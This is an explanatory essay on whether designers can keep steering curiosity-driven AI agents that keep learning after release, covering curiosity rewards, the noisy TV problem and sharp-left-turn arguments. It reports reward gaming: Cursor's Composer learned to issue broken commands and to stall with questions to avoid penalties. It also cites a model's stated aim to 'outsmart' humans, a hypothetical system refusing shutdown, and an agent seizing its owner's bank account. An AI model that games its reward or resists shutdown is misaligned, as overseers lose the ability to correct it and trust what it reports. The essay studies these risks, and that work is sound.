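# Whether designers can still steer curiosity-driven AI agents that keep learning after deployment

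## Curiosity rewards, deployment and the two loops of learning

A curiosity-driven AI agent earns part of its reward for learning something new, whatever the subject. For example, the makers of a household robot might reward it in training for cleaning and tidying, and add a small reward whenever it meets something it failed to predict, so that it will open cupboards, handle unfamiliar objects and pick up skills that nobody listed in advance. In the laboratory, the makers choose the rooms and objects, read the logs, and change the reward if the robot keeps watching the drum of the washing machine. After they sell it, the robot goes on learning in a customer's home, among people, pets and other machines that they didn't choose, and some of what it meets there will result from its own earlier actions. A research agent that plans and runs its own experiments would go through the same change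 when it moves from test problems to open ones.

Views differ on whether designers can still steer what a curiosity-driven agent learns, and what it comes to pursue, after deployment (its release into use). One view is that their methods of control depend on conditions that hold only in training. The other is that the same methods, or similar ones, still work after deployment. The evidence is mostly indirect, because no publicly known, widely deployed system combines a curiosity reward with unrestricted learning in its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that store what it has learned.

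### What the rewards pay for

These agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. A task reward, or extrinsic reward, pays for an outcome the designer wants: a won game, a clean floor, a satisfied user. A curiosity reward, or intrinsic reward, comes from the agent's own learning. The agent might predict what it will see next and receive a reward equal to its prediction error, or it might receive one for reaching a situation it has seldom seen. In the simplest combination the two add up:

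r = r_task + β · r_curiosity

Here r is the total reward at each step and β (beta) is a weight that the designer sets. At β = 0 the agent is rewarded only for the task. The larger β is, the more task reward the agent will give up to find something new.

Designers add the second term because task rewards are often rare. A robot that moves at random may never finish a load of washing, so it may never receive the reward it needs to learn how. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe this as a conflict between exploitation and exploration. An agent that exploits what it already knows collects reward now but may miss something better, while an agent that explores improves its knowledge but delays the reward. Prediction error, uncertainty and novelty all prompt an agent to explore, and it can shift to exploiting as it grows confident. Most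 results so far come from video games, and uses in robotics "remain limited" (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026).

A curiosity reward is content-neutral, meaning that it rewards learning regardless of what the agent learns. A prediction error of a given size earns the same reward whether the agent was surprised by a better way to fold towels, the neighbours' door code or the pattern of damp on a ceiling. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a capable agent with undirected curiosity could ignore the world and study the colours of pebbles for ever. He expects developers to go further, because they want an agent that does a particular task, and the obvious way to get one is to reward that task alongside curiosity. In his example, a developer called Alice rewards her agent both for curiosity and for every rise in her bank balance. Byrnes accepts that this would end badly if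 the agent were more capable than Alice, since taking control of the account would serve it better than working for her, but he still thinks there is a good chance that somebody would try it. The realistic case is therefore a mixed reward, which the designer controls partly through β.

β gives designers less control than it appears to in the formula. In an example with invented numbers, the robot earns a task reward of 10 for a job of 1,000 steps, and β is 0.05. In a laboratory flat that it has explored for weeks, the curiosity reward averages 0.02 a step, so curiosity adds 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1 to the task reward. In a customer's home, where nearly everything is new, the average might be 0.2. Curiosity would then add 10, as much as the task reward, even though β is unchanged. This amount will fall again as the home becomes familiar, unless the agent finds or creates more novelty.

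### The inner loop and the outer loop

Two processes shape an agent of this kind, and they run at different speeds. The inner loop is the learning that the agent does from its own experience: it acts, observes the result, collects r and updates itself. The outer loop is the slower process that sets and corrects the inner one. In AI the outer loop consists mostly of people, who write the task reward, set β, choose the data and the surroundings, inspect what comes out and train again. (Writers on AI safety apply the same pair of terms to human evolution, with natural selection as the outer loop.)

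Almost all lasting learning in today's AI depends on engineers. Dupoux and colleagues describe an assembly line in which engineers collect and filter data, train one component after another and design a separate reward for each. Once deployed, the model learns "essentially *nothing*". They regard this as a defect, because a model in use meets situations unlike those in its training data (a distribution shift). A larger training set cannot solve the problem, since real life keeps changing and producing rare cases.

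The same defect is useful to anyone concerned with control. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of AI systems at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust". If a model worked yesterday, it should work today, whereas one that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a 2026 opinion column, points out that developers do safety testing before release because a model's weights will not change afterwards. If the weights did change, the tests would only show what the model could do on the day it was tested.

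### Three places where learning can go after release

An agent with static weights can still learn in some sense, and how much this matters for control depends on where the learning goes.

The shortest-lived kind of learning takes place within the context window, the text a language model can take into account at one time. If a user corrects a coding assistant, it will follow the correction for the rest of the session and lose it when the session ends. Context windows have grown very large. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, puts that of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels.

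An agent can also store what it learns outside the network, as notes, records of past work, saved skills or tools it wrote for itself. Transformer gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which seems to remember its users because it keeps information from their chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes a more active version, Claude's Dreaming feature, with which agents review previous work and learn from their mistakes between sessions. A person can read such a store and delete entries. But a model with fixed weights and a growing library of notes and tools may still behave quite differently in its sixth month than in its first.

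The third kind changes the model's weights. Its effects last, and they are much harder to inspect because a new habit or fact is spread across a great many numbers. In the broad sense, continual learning is any learning after release that lastingly changes the agent, whether through storage or weights. Much of the press uses the term only for changes to weights, which is why one article can say that AI models cannot learn continually while another describes agents that learn between sessions.

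People disagree about whether the third kind is needed at all. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that it is. The opposing case it describes starts from employers' frequent remark that new staff take six months to become useful. If six months of work fitted into a context window, nobody would have to change the weights. The essay replies that a record that lengthens with every user does not scale, and that human learning compresses experience in a way that helps people to generalise. It also notes that between 30% and 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes on serving users and that the model learns nothing from any of it, which gives laboratories a strong commercial motive to abandon static weights.

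### Which released systems learn in their weights

In late 2026 the leading general-purpose models still learn after release in only the first two ways. Transformer reported that a frontier model's weights are fixed once its developer deploys it, so telling a chatbot it did well does not change them, and Mint described released models the same way. Both are outside accounts, but what is known from inside the laboratories agrees with them. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, named continuous learning in an April 2026 interview as one of the problems researchers still have to solve. People at Anthropic have sounded more hopeful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might prove easier than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during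 2026.

Accounts differ on what holds the laboratories back. Mint guesses that it is probably only concern about safety. Transformer gives more weight to a technical obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes that let a network learn something new overwrite what it knew before. Researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models suffer from it more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Both explanations can be true, because hostile users could still teach bad behaviour to a model that forgot nothing.

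The clearest exception among released products is Composer, the coding model in Cursor's AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates the model's weights from users' behaviour. The software turns users' responses into reward signals. The team collects billions of tokens of these interactions, computes an adjustment to all the weights and tests the new version, then releases it if it has not become noticeably worse. One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5 improved modestly. Its edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

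The post also describes two problems with the reward. The team at first threw out every example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The team found this through monitoring and changed the reward. This is a company's account of its own product, and the reward was a task reward with no curiosity in it. It still shows that people can correct a released model whose weights keep changing, at least where no copy learns on its own and every change passes through a central loop that they run and test. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, and the company attributed its gains to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments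 and new learning methods, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The March post is therefore evidence for Composer 1.5 and not necessarily for its successors.

Research prototypes go further. Google's Titans design couples a large, fixed model with a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Surprise triggers this learning but earns the system no reward. In November 2026 a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign claimed that an openly available model with 27 billion weights had edited some of its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Every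 session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The researchers want a person to approve each self-edited model, and nobody had independently repeated the result.

### A design for agents that learn on their own

Dupoux and colleagues offer the fullest recent plan for moving learning from engineers to the agent itself. All three authors worked on the paper at Meta, and they intend the plan for uses such as home robots and scientific discovery. They present a blueprint, without a working system.

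The design has three parts. System A learns by observation and builds a model that predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting in pursuit of reward. B's actions give A new data, and A's prediction errors give B a curiosity reward. System M does the work that engineers do now. It monitors a few internal signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error or the state of a robot's battery, and uses them to control which data the agent learns from, when it explores, when it plans, and which internal rewards B receives. In the formula above, M replaces the engineers in setting β and can vary it from moment to moment.

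System M does not itself learn during the agent's life. The authors propose to fix it in advance, through an outer loop modelled on evolution. A set of parameters φ plays the part of a genome and determines M along with the starting states A₀ and B₀. In the inner loop the agent then lives in an environment, Env, and updates A and B step by step under M's direction:

A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = Update(M, A_i, B_i, Env)

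At the end of that life, a fitness function L scores the whole course of A and B, and the outer loop adjusts φ to reduce L (a lower score is better). Human designers write only the fitness function and the environments by hand. Because a complete life gives the outer loop a single data point, the method would need millions of simulated lives. According to the paper, existing techniques for problems of this form scale badly to large systems.

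According to the paper, the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it stays aligned with its intended objectives, and designers may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it or constrain it. The paper also warns about proxy signals. Animals evolved to reproduce, but exploration and play drive much of their daily behavior. The internal signals behind such behavior can become mismatched with the environment and lead to addiction or self-harm. An artificial agent that runs on similar signals could fail in similar ways.

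A fixed M would give designers one component that stays as they tested it, which a system that rewrote all of itself would not. Their control would still be partial, because M determines when the agent explores and what counts as surprising in general, while what actually surprises the agent depends on what System A has learned, and A changes every day. An auditor could confirm that M was working exactly as designed and still not know what the agent had become interested in. The authors' main answer is to design fitness functions and training environments carefully before release. They also think there is time to work on this, since they consider fully autonomous learning of broad scope "probably decades away".

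## How designers steer curious agents during training

Researchers have been building curious agents much simpler than the one that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose since the early 1990s, and they have learned a good deal about how to steer them. Most of these agents learned in video games and simulated mazes, and some recent ones solve programming puzzles that they set for themselves. None was a released product. The teams that trained them could watch what the agents did, change their rewards, or change their surroundings. All three methods have worked, although some of the fixes created new problems.

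### Prediction error in a learned feature space

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with rewarding an agent for its errors in predicting every pixel of its next camera image. If the agent watched leaves moving in a breeze, it could never predict the position of every leaf, so its error would stay high and it would keep collecting reward, even though the leaves had no bearing on anything it did. The researchers wanted a reward that covers only what the agent can control and what can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

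Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network, φ, condenses each image s_t into a short list of numbers, its features.
2. A second network, the inverse model, looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action a_t the agent took between them. It trains together with φ, so φ comes to keep whatever helps to identify the agent's own actions.
3. A third network, the forward model, takes φ(s_t) and a_t and predicts the features of the next image. The prediction is φ̂(s_{t+1}).
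4. The curiosity reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones:

r_curiosity = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The designer sets the scaling factor η, which works much like β. The forward model learns from the same prediction errors that generate the reward, so an event tends to produce less reward each time it recurs.

Step 2 determines what counts as new. The agent gets no curiosity reward for an event that leaves the features unchanged, however odd the event looks. The designers choose a training task (guessing the action), and that task determines what matters, so they don't list it themselves.

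Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a 3D maze from the game Doom, where the only task reward was a single point for finding a vest. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest, an agent trained on task reward alone never reached it, while the curious agent always did. When the team filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise, the curious agent still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, though it had mastered the same maze without the noise.

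In Super Mario Bros., the team trained an agent on the first level by curiosity alone and then moved it to the third. With no further learning, it covered an average distance of 319. After more curiosity training on the third level, its average was only 97.5. The agent couldn't get past a certain point, and everything before that point was already familiar, so it received almost no reward. Continued training with so little reward gradually ruined the skills it had learned on the first level. The team could measure the decline because it still had the earlier version of the agent for comparison.

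### Curiosity without a task in 54 environments

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the largest early test of how such agents behave without a task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides, and two mazes. They also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal the objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded only with one point for every step it stays alive will reach a high score.

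"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Agents using the inverse-model features from the 2017 method beat a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from a network with random, fixed weights beat it in 70%, which surprised the researchers. The researchers used the game score only to measure performance, and the agents received no reward for it.

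The researchers think curiosity did so well because people had designed the games. A good game designer puts something new behind each obstacle, so an agent that seeks novelty will usually make progress. Where seeking novelty didn't lead to progress, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. In Pong, the agent prolonged rallies instead of trying to win. When it controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator, the software that runs the old game, broke down and began cycling through colours.

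A high score could also mislead designers about what attracted a curious agent. In Bowling, the agent outscored agents that had trained on the score itself. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* suggests that the agent was drawn to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. With a different scoreboard, the same reward might have led the agent to play differently.

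### The noisy TV

Randomness causes a more serious problem. Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward in general form as surprisal, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened next:

r_curiosity = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here x is what the agent observes. If the outcome is truly random, even a perfect model cannot reduce this reward to zero. The average reward under such a model equals the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. With base-2 logarithms, a door that always opens gives no reward once the agent has learned that it does. A fair coin keeps giving 1 bit per toss, and a television that jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels keeps giving 5 bits per jump. An agent that maximises surprisal should therefore end up watching the television. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of curiosity rewards, had described this problem long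 before, using the example of a screen showing white noise.

The team had not seen this happen in its games, so it built a nine-room maze to provoke it. The agent started in the first room and earned one point for reaching the ninth. It never got there with task reward alone, but with curiosity added it usually learned to get there every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

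The method that ignored white noise in 2017 was vulnerable to the television. In the earlier test, the agent had no influence over the noise, so the inverse model could not use it to infer the agent's actions. The features are designed to keep whatever the agent's actions affect, which includes the picture once the agent has a remote control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) singles out this weakness to noise that the agent can switch on.

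The noisy-TV problem also arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly rooms and rewards hundreds of steps apart. An agent whose reward came from predicting the next state kept walking back and forth between two rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) traced this to "sticky actions", a setting that makes the emulator sometimes repeat the agent's last move instead of its new one. Researchers use it to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, it meant that the agent could not tell whether one more step would carry it through the door, so every attempt was a surprise. The agent averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for one with no curiosity reward.

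The simplest remedy is to change the environment. In the maze, removing the television was enough. In Montezuma's Revenge, changing the environment would mean removing sticky actions, which protect against memorising, so the team changed the reward instead.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues give four possible reasons for a large prediction error: the agent has seen too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it, or training failed to find the best available model. Only the first indicates useful novelty. Random network distillation (RND) replaces the prediction problem with an artificial one in which randomness and lack of capacity should not cause errors.

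The method uses two networks. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it converts each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor, f̂, learns to reproduce f's output on the observations that the agent has collected so far. The curiosity reward is the remaining gap:

r_curiosity = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The right answer for a given x never changes, and f̂ has the same architecture as f, so it could in principle match f exactly. The gap between their outputs should be small on familiar observations and large on unfamiliar ones. An observation therefore counts as new if it is unlike those already collected, whether or not the agent caused it. Designers steer the agent through what it observes and how the software scales those observations. The team found scaling crucial because a fixed random network cannot adjust to its inputs.

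The team also gave the agent separate estimates of future task reward and future curiosity reward, added together as V = V_E + V_I. This let the researchers end the task estimate at "game over" while the curiosity estimate continued. If the task estimate also continued, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat the cycle. OpenAI recounts that its researchers accidentally made the task estimate continue through a bug that set an array to zero, and noticed only because the graph of the value estimate looked suspiciously periodic.

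In the robot example, the same β had different effects in different surroundings. Another adjustment, used in RND, helps with this by dividing the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how widely its returns vary, which keeps the reward's scale more consistent between environments and over time. This makes β easier to choose, but it doesn't change what the agent is curious about.

With these changes the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The researchers also watched it play and noticed a habit they called "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are hard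 to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If so, a reward for rare situations will favour dangerous ones wherever danger keeps them rare.

Later results contradict OpenAI's description of RND as immune to the noisy TV. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), researchers put a noisy TV in another maze and found that the RND agent still earned a substantial reward for watching it. This is probably because the predictor has never trained on each new frame of static, even though the correct prediction for any given frame is fixed. The researchers added a memory of earlier surprises and rewarded the agent for surprises that the memory could not reproduce, whatever their size. With this change, the agent watched the TV less. Among the curiosity methods in the test, only RND with the memory beat an agent without curiosity, by 0.9 to 0.85.

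### Paying for progress instead of error

An older idea avoids static in a different way, by rewarding the agent for getting better at predicting. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed it in the 2000s for robots that choose their own activities. In its simplest form, the reward is the fall in average error ē over an interval τ:

r_curiosity = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

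The agent's prediction error on a television is high but stays the same, so the reward is 5 − 5 = 0. For a familiar door, the reward is 0 − 0 = 0. When the agent is just learning to open a stiff drawer, its error might fall from 3 to 1, which gives a reward of 2. This reward disappears once the agent has mastered the drawer.

Here the designer decides what counts as new by dividing the agent's experience into kinds and choosing τ. If ē mixed all situations, an agent that walked from a difficult room into an easy one would appear to have learned something. If τ is too short, chance fluctuations will look like progress, and if it is too long, the agent will keep receiving reward for what it already knows.

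In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later Burda and colleagues still found such methods hard to scale. One alternative, counting visits to each state, solves the noisy TV problem in small grid worlds but works poorly with camera images, which are hardly ever identical. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* proposes estimating how much of an agent's prediction error comes from randomness that no learning could remove. In 2021, Kanitscheider and colleagues showed that learning progress could be measured reliably on a large scale by tracking an agent's success at a set of tasks. Later attempts to direct curiosity build on their method.

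### Giving curiosity a direction

An agent that escapes every noisy TV can still spend all its time on trivia, like the pebble-studying agent that Byrnes imagined. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity and traces it to the vast amount of information in a realistic environment. The paper cites Howard's 1966 remark that losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

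In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new patterns. Because each pattern is learnable, a reward for learning progress would keep encouraging this behaviour. They argue that every attempt to define what is interesting with a formula has led to behaviour that satisfies the formula without being interesting. They propose asking a language model instead, because it has been trained on a great deal of what people have written about what interests or bores them.

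OMNI chooses which task an agent should practise next. It keeps a moving average of the agent's recent success at each task, p_recent, and a second average that changes more slowly, p_gradual. Learning progress is the gap between them:

progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|

OMNI first adjusts both averages so that gains on rarely solved tasks count for more. Because the gap between them is an absolute value, tasks the agent is forgetting also come up for practice. The language model then receives a list of tasks the agent does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task predicted to be boring by 0.001 and converts the weights into probabilities.

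The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The team treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could not do. BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, had 1,364 tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks the agent learned across 10 runs, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time.

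| How the next task is chosen | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the language model (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model did almost as well as an ideal judge that the researchers built for comparison. But the researchers had also made up the boring tasks, so the experiment shows that the model could recognise a distinction they had already drawn. It also recognised two further kinds of boring task, combinations of interesting tasks and the same task under another name. OMNI appeals to designers because they can steer it with a written prompt and a multiplier, both easy to read and change. However, it selects for what people find interesting, and people find many things interesting that they would not want a robot to look into. For example, it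 might well select the task of finding out the neighbours' door code.

Later work gave language models more of the designer's job. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and write the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the environment for each new task as code. The model cannot hold the whole archive of earlier tasks in memory, so a separate check compares each proposed task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. People still write the prompts and choose the language model, but the system generates the individual rewards and environments that designers used to set by hand.

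### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models themselves. A single model both proposes and solves exercises. To propose one, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to obtain the output. To solve one, it has to supply whichever part is missing: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several examples. The researchers provided only one exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged.

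The proposer's reward depends on how hard the exercise is for the model at that moment. The solver attempts it n times, and r̄ is the share of correct answers:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1
r_propose = 1 − r̄ otherwise

An exercise earns the proposer nothing if the solver always or never gets it right. This is a curiosity reward because it depends on what the model can learn from an exercise, not on its subject. The reward is highest for the hardest exercises that the solver can manage at all, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125.

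To keep the exercises usable, the system rejected programs that crashed or used any of a list of sensitive software packages. It also ran each program twice and rejected it if the results differed. The researchers wanted fixed answers because these are easy to check, but the rule also helps guard against the noisy TV problem. If a program tossed a coin, the solver would guess the result correctly about half the time, and the proposer would earn a reward of 0.5 indefinitely. Running a program twice is a weak safeguard on its own, because two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time.

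A coding model with 7 billion weights, trained without exercises from humans, raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Its final average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. The proposer's reward contributed modestly to the improvement. In a related model, the overall gain was 7.0 points with the reward and 5.6 when the proposer received no training.

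A version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this the "uh-oh moment" and report several instances. They do not establish where it came from, and a strange passage from a small model is weak evidence of any lasting goal. Neither reward measured what the reasoning said, so higher scores could not have revealed the problem, and somebody had to read the text to find it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a system safely and conclude that it still needs oversight.

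### What each means of control presupposes

Observing an agent takes time, and its behaviour must last long enough for someone to see it. The researchers who found the agent walking between two rooms examined it at the end of training, when its behaviour had settled. They could explain what they saw because they knew that sticky actions were switched on. The reasoning in Absolute Zero was in English, and the team could read it before anyone had to act on it. Observers also need to know where to look, because the Bowling score and the Absolute Zero test results would both have been reassuring.

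To change a reward with any confidence, a team has to train agents under both the old reward and the new one, from the same starting point and more than once. Otherwise it can't tell an effect from luck. A team with a single agent and a single history can't make this comparison. Burda and colleagues typically trained on 128 copies of a game at once, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. Even so, one of their averages over five runs differed greatly from a later average over ten. They attributed much of the difference to chance decisions, such as whether an agent went left or right from the first room.

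To steer an agent by changing its environment, designers must know what is in the environment and be able to alter it. The maze had nine rooms and a television that the team had put there. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had a complete list of tasks and knew which ones were out of reach. The filters in Absolute Zero worked on short programs whose results a computer could check within a closed system.

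Being able to reset helps designers steer agents during training. If a new reward turns out badly, they discard the agent and start again from a saved version, and if the agent does something ruinous, the game restarts. An agent that hits the skull in Montezuma's Revenge loses one life. A home robot that sought out rare and dangerous situations would have no such restart, and the argument that designers cannot control agents after deployment starts from this difference.

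## The case that this control ends after deployment

The argument that designers lose control after release began with human evolution rather than curiosity. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they left behind through their children and other relatives. Selection was the outer loop, and what people learned within a lifetime and passed on through culture was the inner loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the inner loop eventually ran too fast for the outer one to correct. He notes that farming, which came late in the rise of modern humans, did not immediately separate what people did from what served their fitness. That separation came when a burst of technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection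 works, and many of the conditions that had tied human behaviour to reproduction failed at about the same time.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), his colleague Nate Soares predicts something similar for AI. In what he calls a "sharp left turn," a system begins to work well in fields far outside its training, but the goals its developers thought they had given it don't carry over. Our ancestors were never selected for skill at rocket engineering, and people still reached the Moon. But after people came to understand genetic fitness, they continued to eat and have sex for pleasure rather than to increase that fitness, and they invented condoms.

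Both writers attribute the difference to how mistakes get corrected. If an agent believes something false, its predictions fail and it learns. If it wants something its designers did not intend, its predictions and plans can still succeed, so experience gives it no reason to change. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, whose systems follow English instructions in video games, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend) is easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply. It still thinks accurately, as it was trained to, but it is no longer willing to let the operators shut it down.

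The only evidence for this is human evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that, but replies that it is the only case so far in which an outer loop produced general intelligence. Some writers dispute even this case, denying that humans have escaped selection. Soares grants that human designers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee trouble and adjust their training. He also admits that he expects little new evidence for his theory before the turn itself, so sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

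### The argument in five premises

Neither essay deals with curiosity rewards. For a curious agent that keeps learning after release, the argument runs as follows:

1. A curiosity reward pays for learning whatever its subject, so what the agent learns, and what it comes to pursue, depend heavily on the situations it meets.
2. In training, designers steer the agent by watching it, changing its reward and choosing its surroundings. They can check the results only in situations that they are able to set up.
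3. After deployment, an agent that can build on its own discoveries keeps putting itself into situations that nobody set up.
4. Its skills carry over to those situations, because the world corrects false beliefs and bad plans. The goals its designers intended may not carry over, because nothing in the world corrects an effective agent for wanting something else.
5. The designers cannot correct its goals in time, because it learns faster than they can respond, exists in too many different copies, or does things that they don't know how to judge.

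If all five premises hold, designers can no longer reliably steer the agent after they release it. The argument depends most on the last premise, because without it the others show only that the agent will surprise its designers, who could then step in, as Cursor's team did when Composer learned to issue broken commands. Designers could lose control of even a perfectly docile agent if they never noticed what needed correcting. A stronger version of the argument adds that a capable agent would resist correction.

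### The story of Ev

Steven Byrnes, who imagined the agent that studies pebbles, thinks evolution is a poor model of how people will build AI. He agrees on this point with Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's and Soares's argument. Byrnes compares a genome to the code a programmer writes and a human lifetime to a training run, so he replaces natural selection with a designer in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

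In a thought experiment, a demigod named Ev is designing humans 100,000 years ago, when people already had bodies and brains much like ours. She wants each human to achieve roughly the highest genetic fitness possible. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm to understand their world and a reward function made of innate drives. Injury hurts, and sugar tastes good, especially when they are hungry. She adds drives for novelty and beauty so that they will explore their surroundings. She then tests groups of humans in Africa as it was at that time and adjusts the design until it works well there. After that, she deploys the design, leaves, and returns in 2025.

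All of Ev's drives are still in place. People like sweet things, eat when they are hungry and enjoy sex, but they also do much that she could not have foreseen. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo. Others dislike the drives she gave them and change them, taking Ozempic to curb their hunger or Adderall to alter their attention. The drive for novelty now leads people to sit indoors and explore video game landscapes. It still works as designed, rewarding people for finding new places, and the games are full of them, but Ev had no video games in her tests.

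Byrnes thinks these changes show that cultures, given enough time and technology, tend to drift toward things that act on innate drives more strongly and directly. Ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl all do so more than anything in Ev's Africa did. He likens this drift to reward hacking, in which an AI agent collects its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. He doesn't claim that individuals chase reward regardless of the consequences, and mentions that he has no wish to take cocaine.

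Ev never found a way to make people want genetic fitness for its own sake, and her tests could not have shown her how much this would later matter. In Africa it hardly mattered, because people who followed their drives behaved much as they would have if they had wanted fitness. Nobody there had heard of genetic fitness, so their choices could not reveal whether they cared about it. Once people could remake their surroundings, their behavior moved further from what wanting fitness would have led them to do. Byrnes remarks that if people did want fitness for its own sake, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

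Ev stands for the programmers, and her long absence for a period in which AI systems work things out without people understanding or approving each step. Byrnes assumes that 100,000 years is too short for selection to change the human design much, so nearly all the change comes from the inner loop. The fixed System M that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose would correspond to Ev's drives.

Byrnes refuses to say whether Ev should be pleased, because she is fictional and several different aims would fit her design. The story shows only that she is surprised and that programmers might be too. It doesn't support the premise that designers cannot respond in time, because Ev never tried. Byrnes accepts this. He doubts that tests before release can justify much confidence, but he says that supervising a running system "really changes the mental image", if people can manage it.

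### Three ingredients of open-ended progress

Ev had designed wasps and trees before, and some of them had surprised her. Usually something outside the species had changed, such as the climate. Now and then a species changed its own habitat, for example by digging holes that altered the soil over the ages. Humans changed theirs with a speed and wildness she had never seen. Byrnes traces the difference to three ingredients, which he also finds in evolution and in individual learning:

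1. *Generation* produces variations, such as mutations, ideas or plans.
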